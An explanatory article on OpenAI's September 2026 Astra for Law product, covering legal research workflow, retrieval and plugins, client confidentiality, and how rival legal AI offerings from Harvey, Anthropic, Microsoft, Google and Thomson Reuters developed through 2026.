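# Astra for Law: OpenAI's legal product of September 2026

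## What lawyers need from AI and who sells it to them

Astra for Law is a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general AI model, set up for research and drafting in US law. OpenAI launched it on 17 September 2026, two weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The launch drew attention because OpenAI already supplied models to companies selling AI to lawyers and was now seeking lawyers as customers too. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) grouped it with similar moves by Google, a month earlier, and by Anthropic, which had been releasing tools for lawyers since January.

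*OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI unveiled a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms on 10 September, slightly before Astra for Law. Both products fit OpenAI's shift from supplying models to selling tools for particular industries, which Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* traced over the preceding year. Law is a hard industry for such a tool because a legal answer is worth little without supporting authority, and finding that authority is a large part of lawyers' work.

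### A research task from start to finish

Suppose a tenant in Denver moves out of an apartment and the landlord keeps the deposit, citing faded paint. The tenant's lawyer needs to know whether Colorado law allows that.

She first determines whose law governs, which here is Colorado's and not federal law. Vanderbilt University's *LLM Legal Research*, a guide for students earning the graduate law degree called an LLM, recommends consulting a secondary source next, such as a treatise or legal encyclopedia. These books explain the law and cite the main statutes and cases, but are not law themselves. Then she looks for the rule. University of Miami Law Library's *Integrated Research Strategy* recommends beginning with statutes, since a statute usually takes precedence over case law. She reads Colorado's statute on security deposits in an annotated edition, which lists court decisions under each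 provision.

If the statute does not settle whether faded paint counts as damage or ordinary wear, she needs cases in which judges have decided the point, and she has to sort them by whether the court hearing her client's claim must follow them. Law that a court must follow is called binding authority or, in many guides, mandatory authority. Newton Gresham Library's *Legal Research Guide* says that lower courts follow higher courts in the same jurisdiction. A Colorado Supreme Court decision on the deposit statute therefore binds a trial judge in Denver. Fort Lewis College's research guide gives the example of a Utah Supreme Court decision, which a Colorado court does not have to follow but might consider if the facts or reasoning were close enough. Lawyers call this persuasive authority. The Miami librarians advise using it only if she finds nothing binding, and checking federal courts that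 have interpreted Colorado law before trying other states.

A decision that favoured tenants ten years ago may no longer apply, because a higher court reversed it or the legislature rewrote the statute. Lawyers check this with a citator, an index of every later document that cites a given case or statute, with notes on how later courts treated it. Lexis has Shepard's, Westlaw has KeyCite and Bloomberg Law has BCite. A researcher with one good case can also use a citator to look up later cases that cite it. She can reasonably stop when new cases keep citing the ones she already has.

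A chatbot can fail her at any of these stages, but inventing a case is especially damaging. Citations follow such a regular pattern that a language model can produce a false one as fluently as a true one. If she asks for Colorado authority on faded paint and gets nothing, she knows that she must keep looking. An invented decision with party names, a court and a page number may lead her to stop looking for the real authority, or to advise the tenant to sue when settling would have been wiser. If she cites the case in a brief, the other side will look it up, and courts have fined lawyers for briefs in which only some of the cases were invented.

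Checking every citation catches bad ones but uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. The State Bar of Nevada's *ChatGPT Review*, which assessed the general chatbot and not a legal product, reported that wrong or unhelpful references often made the chatbot a waste of time on more complex queries. The reviewers were much happier with it for routine letters and summarising documents, where the lawyer has the source text in front of her.

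### Configuration, retrieval and plugins

The usual remedy for invented cases is retrieval, which means searching a collection of sources before answering. Without retrieval, a model writes its answer from patterns it learned in training. With it, the software turns the lawyer's question into searches and gives the matching documents to the model, which writes an answer that cites them. The lawyer can open and read each cited document, which makes it much easier to establish that a case exists. Retrieval does not ensure that the search found the best case, that the model interpreted it correctly, or that no later court has overruled it.

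Retrieval also depends on what the collection contains. OpenAI built Astra for Law around a legal search index covering US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions. In *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, Riley (2026) put the index's size at more than 230 million web addresses.

Riley also said the product "is not a new model". OpenAI calls it a configuration, meaning a model that runs with particular instructions, tools and data, which does not by itself imply retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) listed the additions as settings, tools and context for professional legal work. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research database, took a different approach in August 2026 with Thomson 1.0, a model it built on open-source technology and trained on its own legal content. The maker of a configuration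 can move it to a better general model when one arrives, but the product will probably keep the general model's weaknesses even with a law library attached.

An index of public law doesn't include the tenant's lease or the landlord's letters. Those are in the firm's own software, which ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent Codex can search or act in through a plugin. A lawyer might ask ChatGPT for the deposit clauses in a client's last ten leases, and ChatGPT would use the plugin to search the firm's document store for them. OpenAI announced 26 plugins from legal software companies with the launch, though Ambrogi (2026) noted in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* that OpenAI named only Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters.

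Many plugins rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data sources. A software company describes in a common format what its product can do, such as "search documents" or "open a file", and what information each action needs. A model that works with MCP can then request those actions. Without a shared standard, a company might have to build four separate connections to make its product work with four AI assistants.

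### Confidentiality and privilege

The lawyer will often have to give the software facts about the tenant to get a useful answer. Two separate rules apply to sharing those facts, and people outside the profession tend to confuse them.

The duty of confidentiality, a rule of professional conduct, forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's matter without the client's informed consent, unless an exception applies. It covers information from any source, not just the client. Passing such information to a software supplier is not automatically a breach. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, says in its guide to AI that the rule has not usually required consent for processing by an outside vendor. It finds it plausible to read the rule the same way for AI tools, but expects lawyers to match the tool's safeguards to the sensitivity of the information.

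Attorney-client privilege is a narrower rule of evidence that protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, made for the purpose of legal advice, from being demanded in court. The tenant's email asking her lawyer whether to sue is probably privileged, but the landlord's lawyer can still ask her under oath about the condition of the paint, even if she described it in that email. Privilege is also easier to lose. Spellbook, which sells a competing contract tool and so has an interest in the point, warns that entering client facts into ChatGPT discloses them to a third party and can waive privilege. The law on this is still new. One federal judge, Jed Rakoff, has ruled against privilege for some AI use but left room for it when a client uses business-grade tools at a lawyer's direction.

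### The layers of the market and who pays whom

Several kinds of company stand between a general AI model and the tenant's bill.

| Layer | Examples | What they sell | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Use of general models; assistants such as ChatGPT | Software companies and law firms |
| Legal AI platforms | Harvey, Legora | Research, drafting and document review on other companies' models | Law firms and company legal departments |
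| Legal publishers | Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Bloomberg Law | Edited legal sources, citators and their own AI tools | Law firms, which may pass charges on |
| Document and case-management software | iManage, NetDocuments, Clio, Relativity | Systems for a firm's files, matters and evidence | Law firms and legal departments |
| Law firms | Latham & Watkins, Cooley | Legal advice and representation | Clients |

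Model makers charge software companies by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, put the model's price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, it costs about $1.20 for the model to read a 90,000-word case file and another ten cents for it to write a 1,500-word memo on it. Real tasks cost more because a model may run many searches and produce a lot of reasoning before it answers. Riley reported no price for the version of Astra for Law that software companies will build on.

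Legal AI platforms buy that raw capability and resell it in a form that suits lawyers. By May 2026, Lambert's *Legal AI is dead. Long live Legal AI?* described a market in which Harvey and Legora seemed to be leaving other platforms behind and narrower products were under pressure. Both companies depend on models they do not own. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argued that a better model matters a great deal to them, because legal AI has limited use on its own until it is dependable enough, and then becomes very powerful. But their rivals can use the same model, and OpenAI sells it directly to their customers, so a platform has to justify its price by what it adds.

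Publishers' collections have been a stronger defence. Court opinions are public, but assembling a complete and current set is slow and expensive. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?*, written in late 2023, described how that difficulty kept newcomers out. ROSS Intelligence, an AI research startup, accused Thomson Reuters of withholding its collection of public law and said ROSS had to buy cases piecemeal from smaller suppliers. Ravel Law worked with Harvard's law library to scan every opinion in the library's printed volumes.

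The barrier has since fallen somewhat. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, gathers opinions from court websites and through agreements with courts, and it supplies the case law in OpenAI's index. In 2023 its coverage of recent opinions was nearly complete for appeals courts but thin for federal trial courts, and it generally lacked state trial decisions. Publishers also sell material that opinions don't contain, such as editors' summaries, treatises and the citators that lawyers rely on for the last step of research. Access to cases is still valuable enough for companies to fight over it in court. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Clio had sued to avoid resuming a case-law feed to ROSS, which was trying to reopen after closing in 2021.

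Firms often pay publishers a flat rate, but according to the Vanderbilt guide, they still track each lawyer's use so that they can bill clients for research. The tenant may therefore end up paying for part of a Westlaw subscription.

The fourth layer holds the material that no publisher or model maker has: contracts, emails, evidence and the record of who is working on what. Several kinds of company hold this material. Microsoft's partners in its own legal product of October 2026 included companies that store documents and matter files, provide electronic signatures, or sell e-discovery software, which searches large bodies of evidence before trial (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*). A plugin leaves the files with these companies but lets the lawyer work with them in another company's software.

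Most of the large companies work in more than one layer. OpenAI supplies Harvey and Legora and also competes with them for the same firms' budgets. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, an AI assistant called CoCounsel and a document-sharing system called HighQ. It also trains a model and connects its products to ChatGPT. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Riley that "the value is not in connectivity alone" and that lawyers also need trusted sources, context and governance. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells all three, but the tenant's case suggests he is at least partly right.

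Law firms were buying from several kinds of vendor at once. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 500 member firms that the International Legal Technology Association published just before the launch. Asked which AI tools they were using or exploring, 76% named Microsoft 365 Copilot, 44% CoCounsel, 44% Anthropic's Claude, 43% Harvey, 22% ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI's version for large organisations) and 16% Legora. These figures are poor measures of daily use because "exploring" can mean very little.

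Adoption varied widely with firm size. Harvey reached 84% of firms with 700 or more lawyers but 22% of those with fewer than 50, while Claude reached 64% and 42%. OpenAI was therefore selling into a market where many firms already had a general assistant and most of the biggest also had a legal AI platform.

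## AI companies move into legal work, 2022 to August 2026

OpenAI entered the legal market as an investor. In 2022 Winston Weinberg, a first-year associate at the law firm O'Melveny, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer landlord and tenant questions from a Reddit forum. They showed the answers to attorneys, who would have sent 86 of 100 to the client without editing, according to Weinberg's account in OpenAI's *Harvey*. Fortune (2025) reported that the pair emailed what they had built to OpenAI and its general counsel, and that a meeting with OpenAI's leadership on 4 July led to the OpenAI Startup Fund's first investment. Their company, Harvey, dates that seed round to August 2022 on its *Careers* page.

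### A model trained on case law

Harvey wanted software that could answer a client's question in full and cite a source for every point. It first tried retrieval and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on chosen examples), but neither worked well enough. Weinberg said that retrieval could answer simple questions in a field the lawyer didn't know, but that researching case law is "finding ammo for your argument". The tenant's lawyer in Denver, for example, wants the decisions whose facts most resemble her client's, and those decisions may share few words with her question.

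Harvey and OpenAI therefore trained a custom version of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI announced it in 2024. They started with Delaware case law and then added case law from the rest of the United States, for the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, or very roughly 7.5 billion words. They wanted to build knowledge of the cases, and ways of reasoning about them, into the model itself.

Harvey tested the custom model by showing attorneys at 10 of the largest law firms its answers beside GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The attorneys preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time. Weinberg said this was usually because they were longer and more complete, dealt with the nuances of the question and covered more of the relevant cases. OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses, and Weinberg said the model did not make up cases.

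The preference is too strong to dismiss, but it doesn't show how accurate the model was. Readers often favour longer answers, and an 83% increase means little without the starting rate. The published comparison was also with GPT-4 rather than the retrieval systems Harvey had already built, so it doesn't show how much of the gain better search would have produced.

At the time, Harvey treated the model itself as a product. LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (May 2024) reported that the company would open its products to more buyers later that year, starting with its case-law models.

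### General models overtake Harvey's system

In 2024 Harvey also published BigLaw Bench, a set of tasks modelled on the work of large law firms. Lawyers wrote a scoring guide for each task, and the main score estimates how much of a finished, lawyer-quality piece of work the AI produced. A separate score measures whether a reader can trace the AI's statements to source documents. In Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, the company's own assistant models scored 74%, higher than every general model Harvey tested. Harvey later said the general models of that period scored about 60%.

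Harvey's lead over general models lasted less than a year. On 13 May 2025, the company announced that seven general models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, beat the Harvey system it had originally tested (Harvey, 2025). The same day Harvey, which was OpenAI's first startup investment, added models from OpenAI's two main rivals, Anthropic and Google, to its platform.

GPT-5 scored 89.22% on Harvey's BigLaw Bench in August 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025). Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reported that the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored about 90% by February 2026.

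Although Harvey designed and ran this benchmark, it had little reason to exaggerate a result that made its own earlier work look dated. But the seven models of May 2025 ran inside Harvey's software, which Harvey had tuned for them, so they had help that a plain chatbot would not have. They also beat Harvey's 2024 assistant, not the case-law model, so the scores don't establish that a general model had overtaken the case-law model at finding cases.

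Even so, the result weakened the argument for special training. A custom model improves on the general model of its day, so the work has to be repeated, or at least rechecked, whenever a much better general model comes out. Harvey had spent heavily on making models reason about law, and new models were arriving with that ability. Harvey said it could now concentrate on how its software did tasks and used each firm's own knowledge. When the case-law model came out, Pereyra had similarly advised other founders to attempt harder versions of a problem, so that the next model would not solve it "as a side effect".

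Harvey made choosing among models part of its product, with software that could send each step of a task to the model that did it best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was excellent at drafting but weak at trial preparation because it handled rules of evidence such as hearsay badly. Small differences between models also compound over a long task. If a model completes 80% of the work at each of three steps, only about half of the job gets done (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

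Legal research remained harder for AI models than drafting or analysis. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, March 2026) presented a new Harvey test made of US case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. Harvey picked the problems because models failed them, so the results don't show how often a model will fail on ordinary questions. They do suggest that models still needed a good legal library even as their reasoning improved.

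### Anthropic and Microsoft start with contracts

If general models could now do much of the work, their makers could offer them to lawyers directly rather than through companies like Harvey. Anthropic moved first. It had recently released Cowork, a desktop tool in which its model Claude carries out office tasks, and on 30 January 2026 it added 11 free, open-source plugins for jobs such as sales, finance and law. Each plugin is a bundle of instructions, commands and connectors, Anthropic's term for links to other software. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance.

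Many press accounts give a slightly later date. *Anthropic's Claude Legal Plugin* (2026) gives 3 February, the day legal publishers' shares fell. It lists the plugin's main tasks as contract review, sorting non-disclosure agreements, compliance tracking and legal briefings, and notes Anthropic's warning that a licensed attorney must review the output.

The plugin suited companies' own legal departments better than law firms. A department that handles hundreds of routine sales contracts could get it with a Claude subscription that its sales and finance teams might already use, and could rewrite it without waiting for a vendor. LawNext's *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026) made both points and concluded that the plugin was not yet a major threat to legal software companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI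 Tool* (2026) said the danger was mainly to vendors whose products added little to someone else's model.

In April Anthropic released a test version of Claude for Microsoft Word, with contract review as its first example. Microsoft launched its own Legal Agent in Word on 30 April. Artificial Lawyer reported in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word* that it understood a team from Robin AI, a contract-software startup, had been central to the product.

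The agent compares a contract, clause by clause, with a playbook, which is an organisation's written list of the terms it will accept. If the playbook limits the company's liability to one year's fees and the other side's draft has no limit, the agent flags the clause and proposes the approved wording as a tracked change, which a lawyer accepts or rejects. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, explained that Microsoft applies the edits with conventional code, which gives the same result each time, rather than relying on a language model to write every revision straight into the document. The code keeps the formatting and earlier tracked changes intact, because both sides in a negotiation need to know exactly who changed what.

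Microsoft had an obvious advantage because it owned Word, the program in which lawyers draft, but it released the agent cautiously. At first only US members of Frontier, its early-access programme, could use the agent, and only in Word for Windows. Several customers who believed they qualified commented under the announcement that they couldn't find it. Microsoft extended the preview worldwide in mid-June and renamed the agent Copilot for Legal. Microsoft (2026) still gave no date for general release in its customer notice of 7 October.

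### Anthropic's larger release and CourtListener

Anthropic's second legal release, on 12 May, covered much more than contracts. *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) listed more than 20 connectors and 12 plugins. Nine of the plugins covered fields of practice, including employment, privacy, intellectual property and litigation. The other three were for law students, for legal clinics and for finding instructions that other users had written. Each plugin began with questions about the team's playbook, its appetite for risk and whom to consult on difficult points. Anthropic said lawyers had become Cowork's most engaged users among office professions, but it gave no figures.

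The connectors linked to document stores such as iManage and NetDocuments, evidence-review systems such as Relativity and Everlaw, and several research databases. Two of the research connectors served quite different customers.

Thomson Reuters connected Claude to CoCounsel, which by the company's count draws on 1.9 billion Westlaw and Practical Law documents. A lawyer working in Claude could send CoCounsel a question and get back an answer with sources, but LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) described the link as an extension for existing subscribers. Thomson Reuters was also rebuilding CoCounsel with Anthropic's software for making agents. Claude was therefore both a component of CoCounsel and a competing place to start the same research, a pattern that LawNext's *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) described as becoming common.

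Free Law Project connected its CourtListener database to AI assistants such as Claude, and anyone with a free account could use the connector. It let Claude search millions of federal and state opinions, read federal court filings, find which later cases cite a decision and check whether the citations in a brief are real. *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener* (O'Diah, 2026) explains that the nonprofit built dedicated tools for the most common jobs and two general tools that let Claude look up how any other part of the database works and then query it, because a separate tool for every function would have used up too much of the text a model can handle at once.

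Claude could not use the CourtListener connector for the last step of research, checking whether a case was still good law, because Free Law Project was still building its citator. Claude could only list the later decisions that cited the tenant's best case. Thomson Reuters could supply KeyCite's signals on whether the case was still good law. The research company Descrybe also offered a check on how later courts had treated a case, through another of Anthropic's connectors.

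Opinions differed on how much this would help people without lawyers. Ambrogi (2026), in *Legal Research for Everyone*, thought the partnership with Free Law Project potentially mattered more than anything Anthropic was offering law firms, because anyone with a legal problem could now get answers based on real cases. O'Diah said that the connector would at first be most useful to people who already knew how to work with legal data, and that the nonprofit did not claim to have solved the problem of access to justice. O'Diah's judgement seems better, since a tenant who receives three genuine Colorado opinions still has to work out which one binds the court and what to file. Anthropic also offered discounts to legal aid groups and public defenders, whose lawyers can do that work.

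The partnership was not exclusive. Free Law Project published instructions for other assistants at the start, and by July Lissner (2026) was promoting the connector for both Claude and ChatGPT in *For 30 Days, We're Doubling Free and Member Access*. ChatGPT users could therefore search CourtListener months before OpenAI had a legal product.

### OpenAI hires Jason Boehmig

OpenAI's own plans became public when it hired Jason Boehmig to lead product development for the legal industry. Legaltech News' *OpenAI Moves Into Legal Tech With Hire of Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig* (2026) reported the appointment on 1 June. The details come from Boehmig's LinkedIn post, which LawNext's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI to Develop Products* (2026) reprinted in full.

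Boehmig was a corporate lawyer at Fenwick & West before he co-founded Ironclad in 2014. Ironclad makes software for drafting, negotiating and storing contracts. Its AI Assist, which suggests contract edits, ran on OpenAI's models. Boehmig, then chief executive, said in an OpenAI case study that AI Assist cut a first pass through a contract from about 40 minutes to two. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025 but was still Ironclad's executive chairman and a board member when he joined OpenAI.

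This put him in an awkward position, because a legal product from OpenAI would probably review contracts, as Anthropic's and Microsoft's already did, and so compete with Ironclad and other companies that bought OpenAI's models. In his post, he tried to reassure them by writing that no company could do it alone, "even a frontier lab", and asking software builders to get in touch. He did not describe a product or give a date. Astra for Law followed three and a half months later.

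### Google sells to large firms

Google Cloud launched a preview of Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August. Its first customers were legal teams at Cleary, Freshfields, Weil and Williams & Connolly. Google Cloud (2026) listed prepared instructions for tasks such as drafting briefs, checking citations, reviewing contracts and handling people's requests to know what data a company holds about them. For a motion to seal, which asks a court to keep a filing from the public, the software picks out sensitive terms for a lawyer to confirm.

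Much of Google's pitch was about control. The company said that a firm's files, questions and answers would stay inside the firm's private part of Google's cloud, and that the software would apply the information barriers already set in the firm's document systems. A large firm's technology department could also keep a log of what the software did. Anthropic's first plugin, by comparison, was a set of files saved on one user's computer.

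Consulting firms including Accenture, Deloitte and KPMG were partners in the launch. The Next Web's *Google Cloud has launched Gemini Enterprise for Legal* pointed out that large firms usually get this kind of software through such companies. It also said that Google had not published a price, which made it hard to judge whether mid-sized firms could afford the product.

### Thomson Reuters trains its own model

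The day before, Thomson Reuters had launched Thomson 1.0. The company argued that a strong general model needs training on legal sources as well as access to them (Thomson Reuters, 2026), which reopened a question that BigLaw Bench had seemed to settle.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built its model from Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes its internal parameters so that others can run and retrain it. The company continued the model's training on material from Westlaw, Practical Law, the tax service Checkpoint and Reuters news, and then on legal tasks that lawyers had helped to design and score. The final training run cost less than $450,000, and the whole project, including staff, experiments and experts, cost about $40 million.

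The main technical risk was forgetting. A model that studies one field intensively can lose other abilities, and Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, singled out the ability to follow instructions, without which a legal answer may ignore the client's format or apply the wrong state's law. The team made keeping general skills one of the goals of training. The scores in percent that Chen and colleagues published suggest that this largely worked:

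| Test | Thomson 1.0 | Qwen3.5 (starting model) | GLM-5.2 (general, open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of legal tests | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Long legal research reports | 88.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Harvey's test of multi-step legal tasks | 85.7 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Following instructions | 91.4 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 43.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

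Thomson is clearly better at legal work than the model it came from, especially on tasks with many steps, and only slightly worse at coding. But GLM-5.2, a newer general model without Thomson Reuters' training, scored within a third of a point of Thomson on the legal average.

Thomson Reuters' publicity used more favourable comparisons. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, placed Thomson ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they tested GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode and let Thomson use extra computation. They also gave 53 legal research questions to Thomson, connected to Westlaw and Practical Law, and to leading general models that searched the open web. The share of claims supported by their citations was 0.83 for Thomson and 0.65 and 0.68 for two of the general models. That gap may come mostly from Westlaw. On the long research reports in the table, where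 every model had the same tools, Opus 4.8 did better than Thomson.

The stronger argument for Thomson is that Thomson Reuters can run it without paying Anthropic or OpenAI for each token, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price. The company can also move to a better open-weight model and repeat the training, which Kardos-Nyheim said the team had already done many times. Harvey relied on OpenAI to do this for its case-law model.

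Thomson Reuters first used its Thomson model in Tabular Analysis, the part of CoCounsel that reads large batches of documents and fills in a table of what they contain. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) noted that administrators could choose another model for this feature. CoCounsel continued to use outside models for other work. Its rebuilt version, made with Anthropic's agent software, had gone on general sale on 20 August, four days before Thomson's launch.

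### What was on sale at the end of August

| Company | Product in 2026 | What it sold | Who could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Legal plugins, 30 January and 12 May | Instructions for legal tasks and links to legal software, inside Claude | Any paying Claude user; discounts for legal aid |
| Microsoft | Legal Agent in Word, 30 April | Contract review and tracked changes | Copilot customers in its early-access programme |
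| Google | Gemini Enterprise for Legal, 25 August | Legal tasks, links and central controls on its cloud | Large firms and legal departments, in preview |
| Thomson Reuters | Thomson 1.0, 24 August | Its own model for reviewing documents in bulk | CoCounsel customers |
| OpenAI | No legal product yet | General models and ChatGPT | Software companies such as Harvey, and firms directly |

Links to legal software did little to distinguish these products. Google named 11 outside systems that its product could reach. Anthropic had already connected Claude to 10 of them in May, including Harvey, iManage, CourtListener and Thomson Reuters, but not to LexisNexis. Software companies had good reason to connect to every assistant their customers might use, so OpenAI could expect many of the same partners. None of the three model makers had yet announced its own large search index of US law, and Anthropic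 and Google relied on other organisations' databases for primary law.

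## The launch of 17 September 2026 and how the product works

OpenAI announced its own search index of US law on 17 September as part of Astra for Law. It called the whole offer OpenAI for Law and described it as a powerful model, workflows that firms could design themselves, links to legal data and controls for confidential client work. Law firms would use Astra for Law in ChatGPT, and legal software companies would build it into their own products.

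### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's additions

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the general model underlying Astra for Law, on 3 September. It had delayed that release for extra safety tests because it thought the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI designed the model to work directly inside other software, instead of only recommending what a person should do next. In the demonstration video, the model formatted a legal contract.

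OpenAI also said that the model was better at following a company's voice, templates and design standards. That matters to law firms, which often have strong views on how a memo or a brief should look. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model can take in up to 922,000 tokens at once, or roughly 690,000 words, which is enough for seven case files of 90,000 words each. It may still miss an important detail in a file that fits within that limit.

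OpenAI added settings, instructions, the search index and a way for firms to build their own workflows.

It is unclear which settings OpenAI changed. One may be reasoning effort, which has five levels in GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. At higher levels, the model works longer and uses more tokens before it answers. Lawyers would usually rather wait a few minutes than miss a case, so a legal version might well use a high level.

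The instructions cover legal analysis and writing. A model receives such instructions as text, along with the lawyer's question. They might require the model to separate facts from assumptions, look for binding authority first, and report cases that hurt the client as well as those that help. Instructions are easy to write and revise, but a model may not follow them every time.

Firms could add their own methods through skills, which are packages of instructions and files that GPT-6 Astra loads when they are relevant to a task. The model can also search a customer's files and use outside tools through MCP. A firm that handles many deposit disputes could write a skill containing its standard demand letter, a list of deadlines and a note on which arguments have worked before local judges. A new associate would then get the firm's usual approach without having to ask. Anthropic had offered much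 the same thing since January, with legal plugins that users could rewrite.

None of these additions requires retraining the model, and OpenAI described no further training on law at the launch. Customers couldn't retrain it either, since the documentation lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra. Harvey therefore could not repeat with this model the training behind its 2024 case-law model.

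If OpenAI only configured the model, Astra for Law received no more legal training than GPT-6 Astra did. Any advantage on legal questions would then have to come from OpenAI's instructions and the material the model can look up.

### The legal search index

The model's knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, 140 days before the launch. Without a search, its answers could not reflect a statute amended in June or a court decision issued in August. OpenAI adds material to the index every day, but a new decision may still take time to appear because the court has to publish it and someone has to collect it.

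The index contains only primary law, meaning the law itself rather than commentary on it. This includes court decisions, statutes, agency rulings and court rules. The court rules are useful because they set deadlines, page limits and filing requirements, and a lawyer can lose a good case by failing to meet one.

The index's published size of more than 230 million is a count of web addresses, so it doesn't measure how many cases or statutes the index contains. A state may put each section of its code on a separate page, and the same court opinion may appear on two or three websites. Other companies count different things. LawNext's *Descrybe Brings Verified Legal Research to ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure for the research company Descrybe, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Having Already Launched a Claude Connector, Trellis Extends AI Access* (2026) gives one for Trellis, which specialises in state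 trial courts.

| Collection | Size, by its owner's count | What the owner counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's legal search index | More than 230 million | Web addresses with US primary law |
| Descrybe | More than 300 million | Structured records of primary law, including summaries and citations |
| Westlaw and Practical Law, as CoCounsel uses them | 1.9 billion | Documents |
| Trellis | More than 2.5 billion | State trial court records |

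Trellis covers by far the narrowest subject but has the most records, since one lawsuit can produce dozens of them. A lawyer choosing between these collections should ask which courts and years each one covers.

### Free Law Project and the 99.9% figure

Free Law Project's CourtListener database supplies the index's case law. According to OpenAI's announcement, CourtListener holds over 99.9% of published US precedential case law. Before the launch, Free Law Project already listed OpenAI among the organisations it worked with.

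A nonprofit could build a collection that close to complete partly because Harvard had scanned printed opinions. Harvard's collection runs only to 2020 and leaves out opinions that courts first issued in digital form. LLRX reported that CourtListener mostly filled that gap. Ravel Law had held exclusive commercial rights to the Harvard scans for eight years, and free access was due to begin officially in February 2024.

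ChatGPT users can reach Free Law Project's material through Astra for Law, which searches the opinions in OpenAI's index, or through the nonprofit's CourtListener plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise. The plugin connects directly to Free Law Project's database and reaches records from PACER, the federal courts' paid system for viewing filings. The nonprofit's archive of those records holds hundreds of millions of docket entries (a docket is the running list of everything filed in a case) and millions of documents. OpenAI did not name court filings among the sources in its index, so a lawyer who wants to read the other side's briefs from an earlier federal case would probably need the plugin or another database.

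OpenAI's rivals could also use CourtListener. A Claude connector came in May, and in August Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced a similar link for Google's legal product. The link offered Google's customers case law, federal filings, citation networks, transcripts of oral arguments and alerts about new developments. OpenAI added its own index, which put those cases beside statutes, regulations and rules so that a single search could cover them all.

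The 99.9% figure is impressive, but it covers less than it seems to. Its base is "published" and "precedential" case law, which means decisions that courts have issued as precedent for later cases. Even there, up to 1,000 opinions in every million could be missing. Several other kinds of material fall outside the figure altogether:

- Unpublished decisions. Courts use this label for decisions that they do not intend as precedent, even when anyone can read them online. Most decisions of the federal appeals courts are unpublished. Lawyers can often cite them as persuasive authority, and one with nearly identical facts can be more useful than a published case that is only loosely similar. CourtListener has many of them, but the percentage doesn't measure how many.
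- State trial court rulings. Deposit disputes usually end in a local trial court, and few of them produce a published opinion. A lawyer who wants to know how a particular judge treats claims about paint needs records of the kind that Trellis sells.
- Editorial notes. These include publishers' summaries and the lists of cases in the Denver lawyer's annotated statute.
- Citator signals. A database can hold every opinion and still not warn a lawyer that a later court overruled one of them. Free Law Project was still building its own citator.
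- Foreign law. A US firm advising on a contract under English law would need another source, since the index covers only the United States.

The lack of a citator is probably the most serious of these omissions for everyday research, because an overruled case looks the same as one that is still good law.

Descrybe's work gives some idea of what filling these gaps takes. It used OpenAI's models to process more than 500 billion tokens to classify, summarise and analyse US legal materials, including how courts treated earlier cases. Reading that much text would cost about $5 million at GPT-6 Astra's launch price for input, though Descrybe presumably used cheaper models for much of it. That is a large bill for a startup but a small one for OpenAI. Getting the results right is harder, because lawyers rely on a citator to catch other people's mistakes.

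### An invented question, from facts to draft

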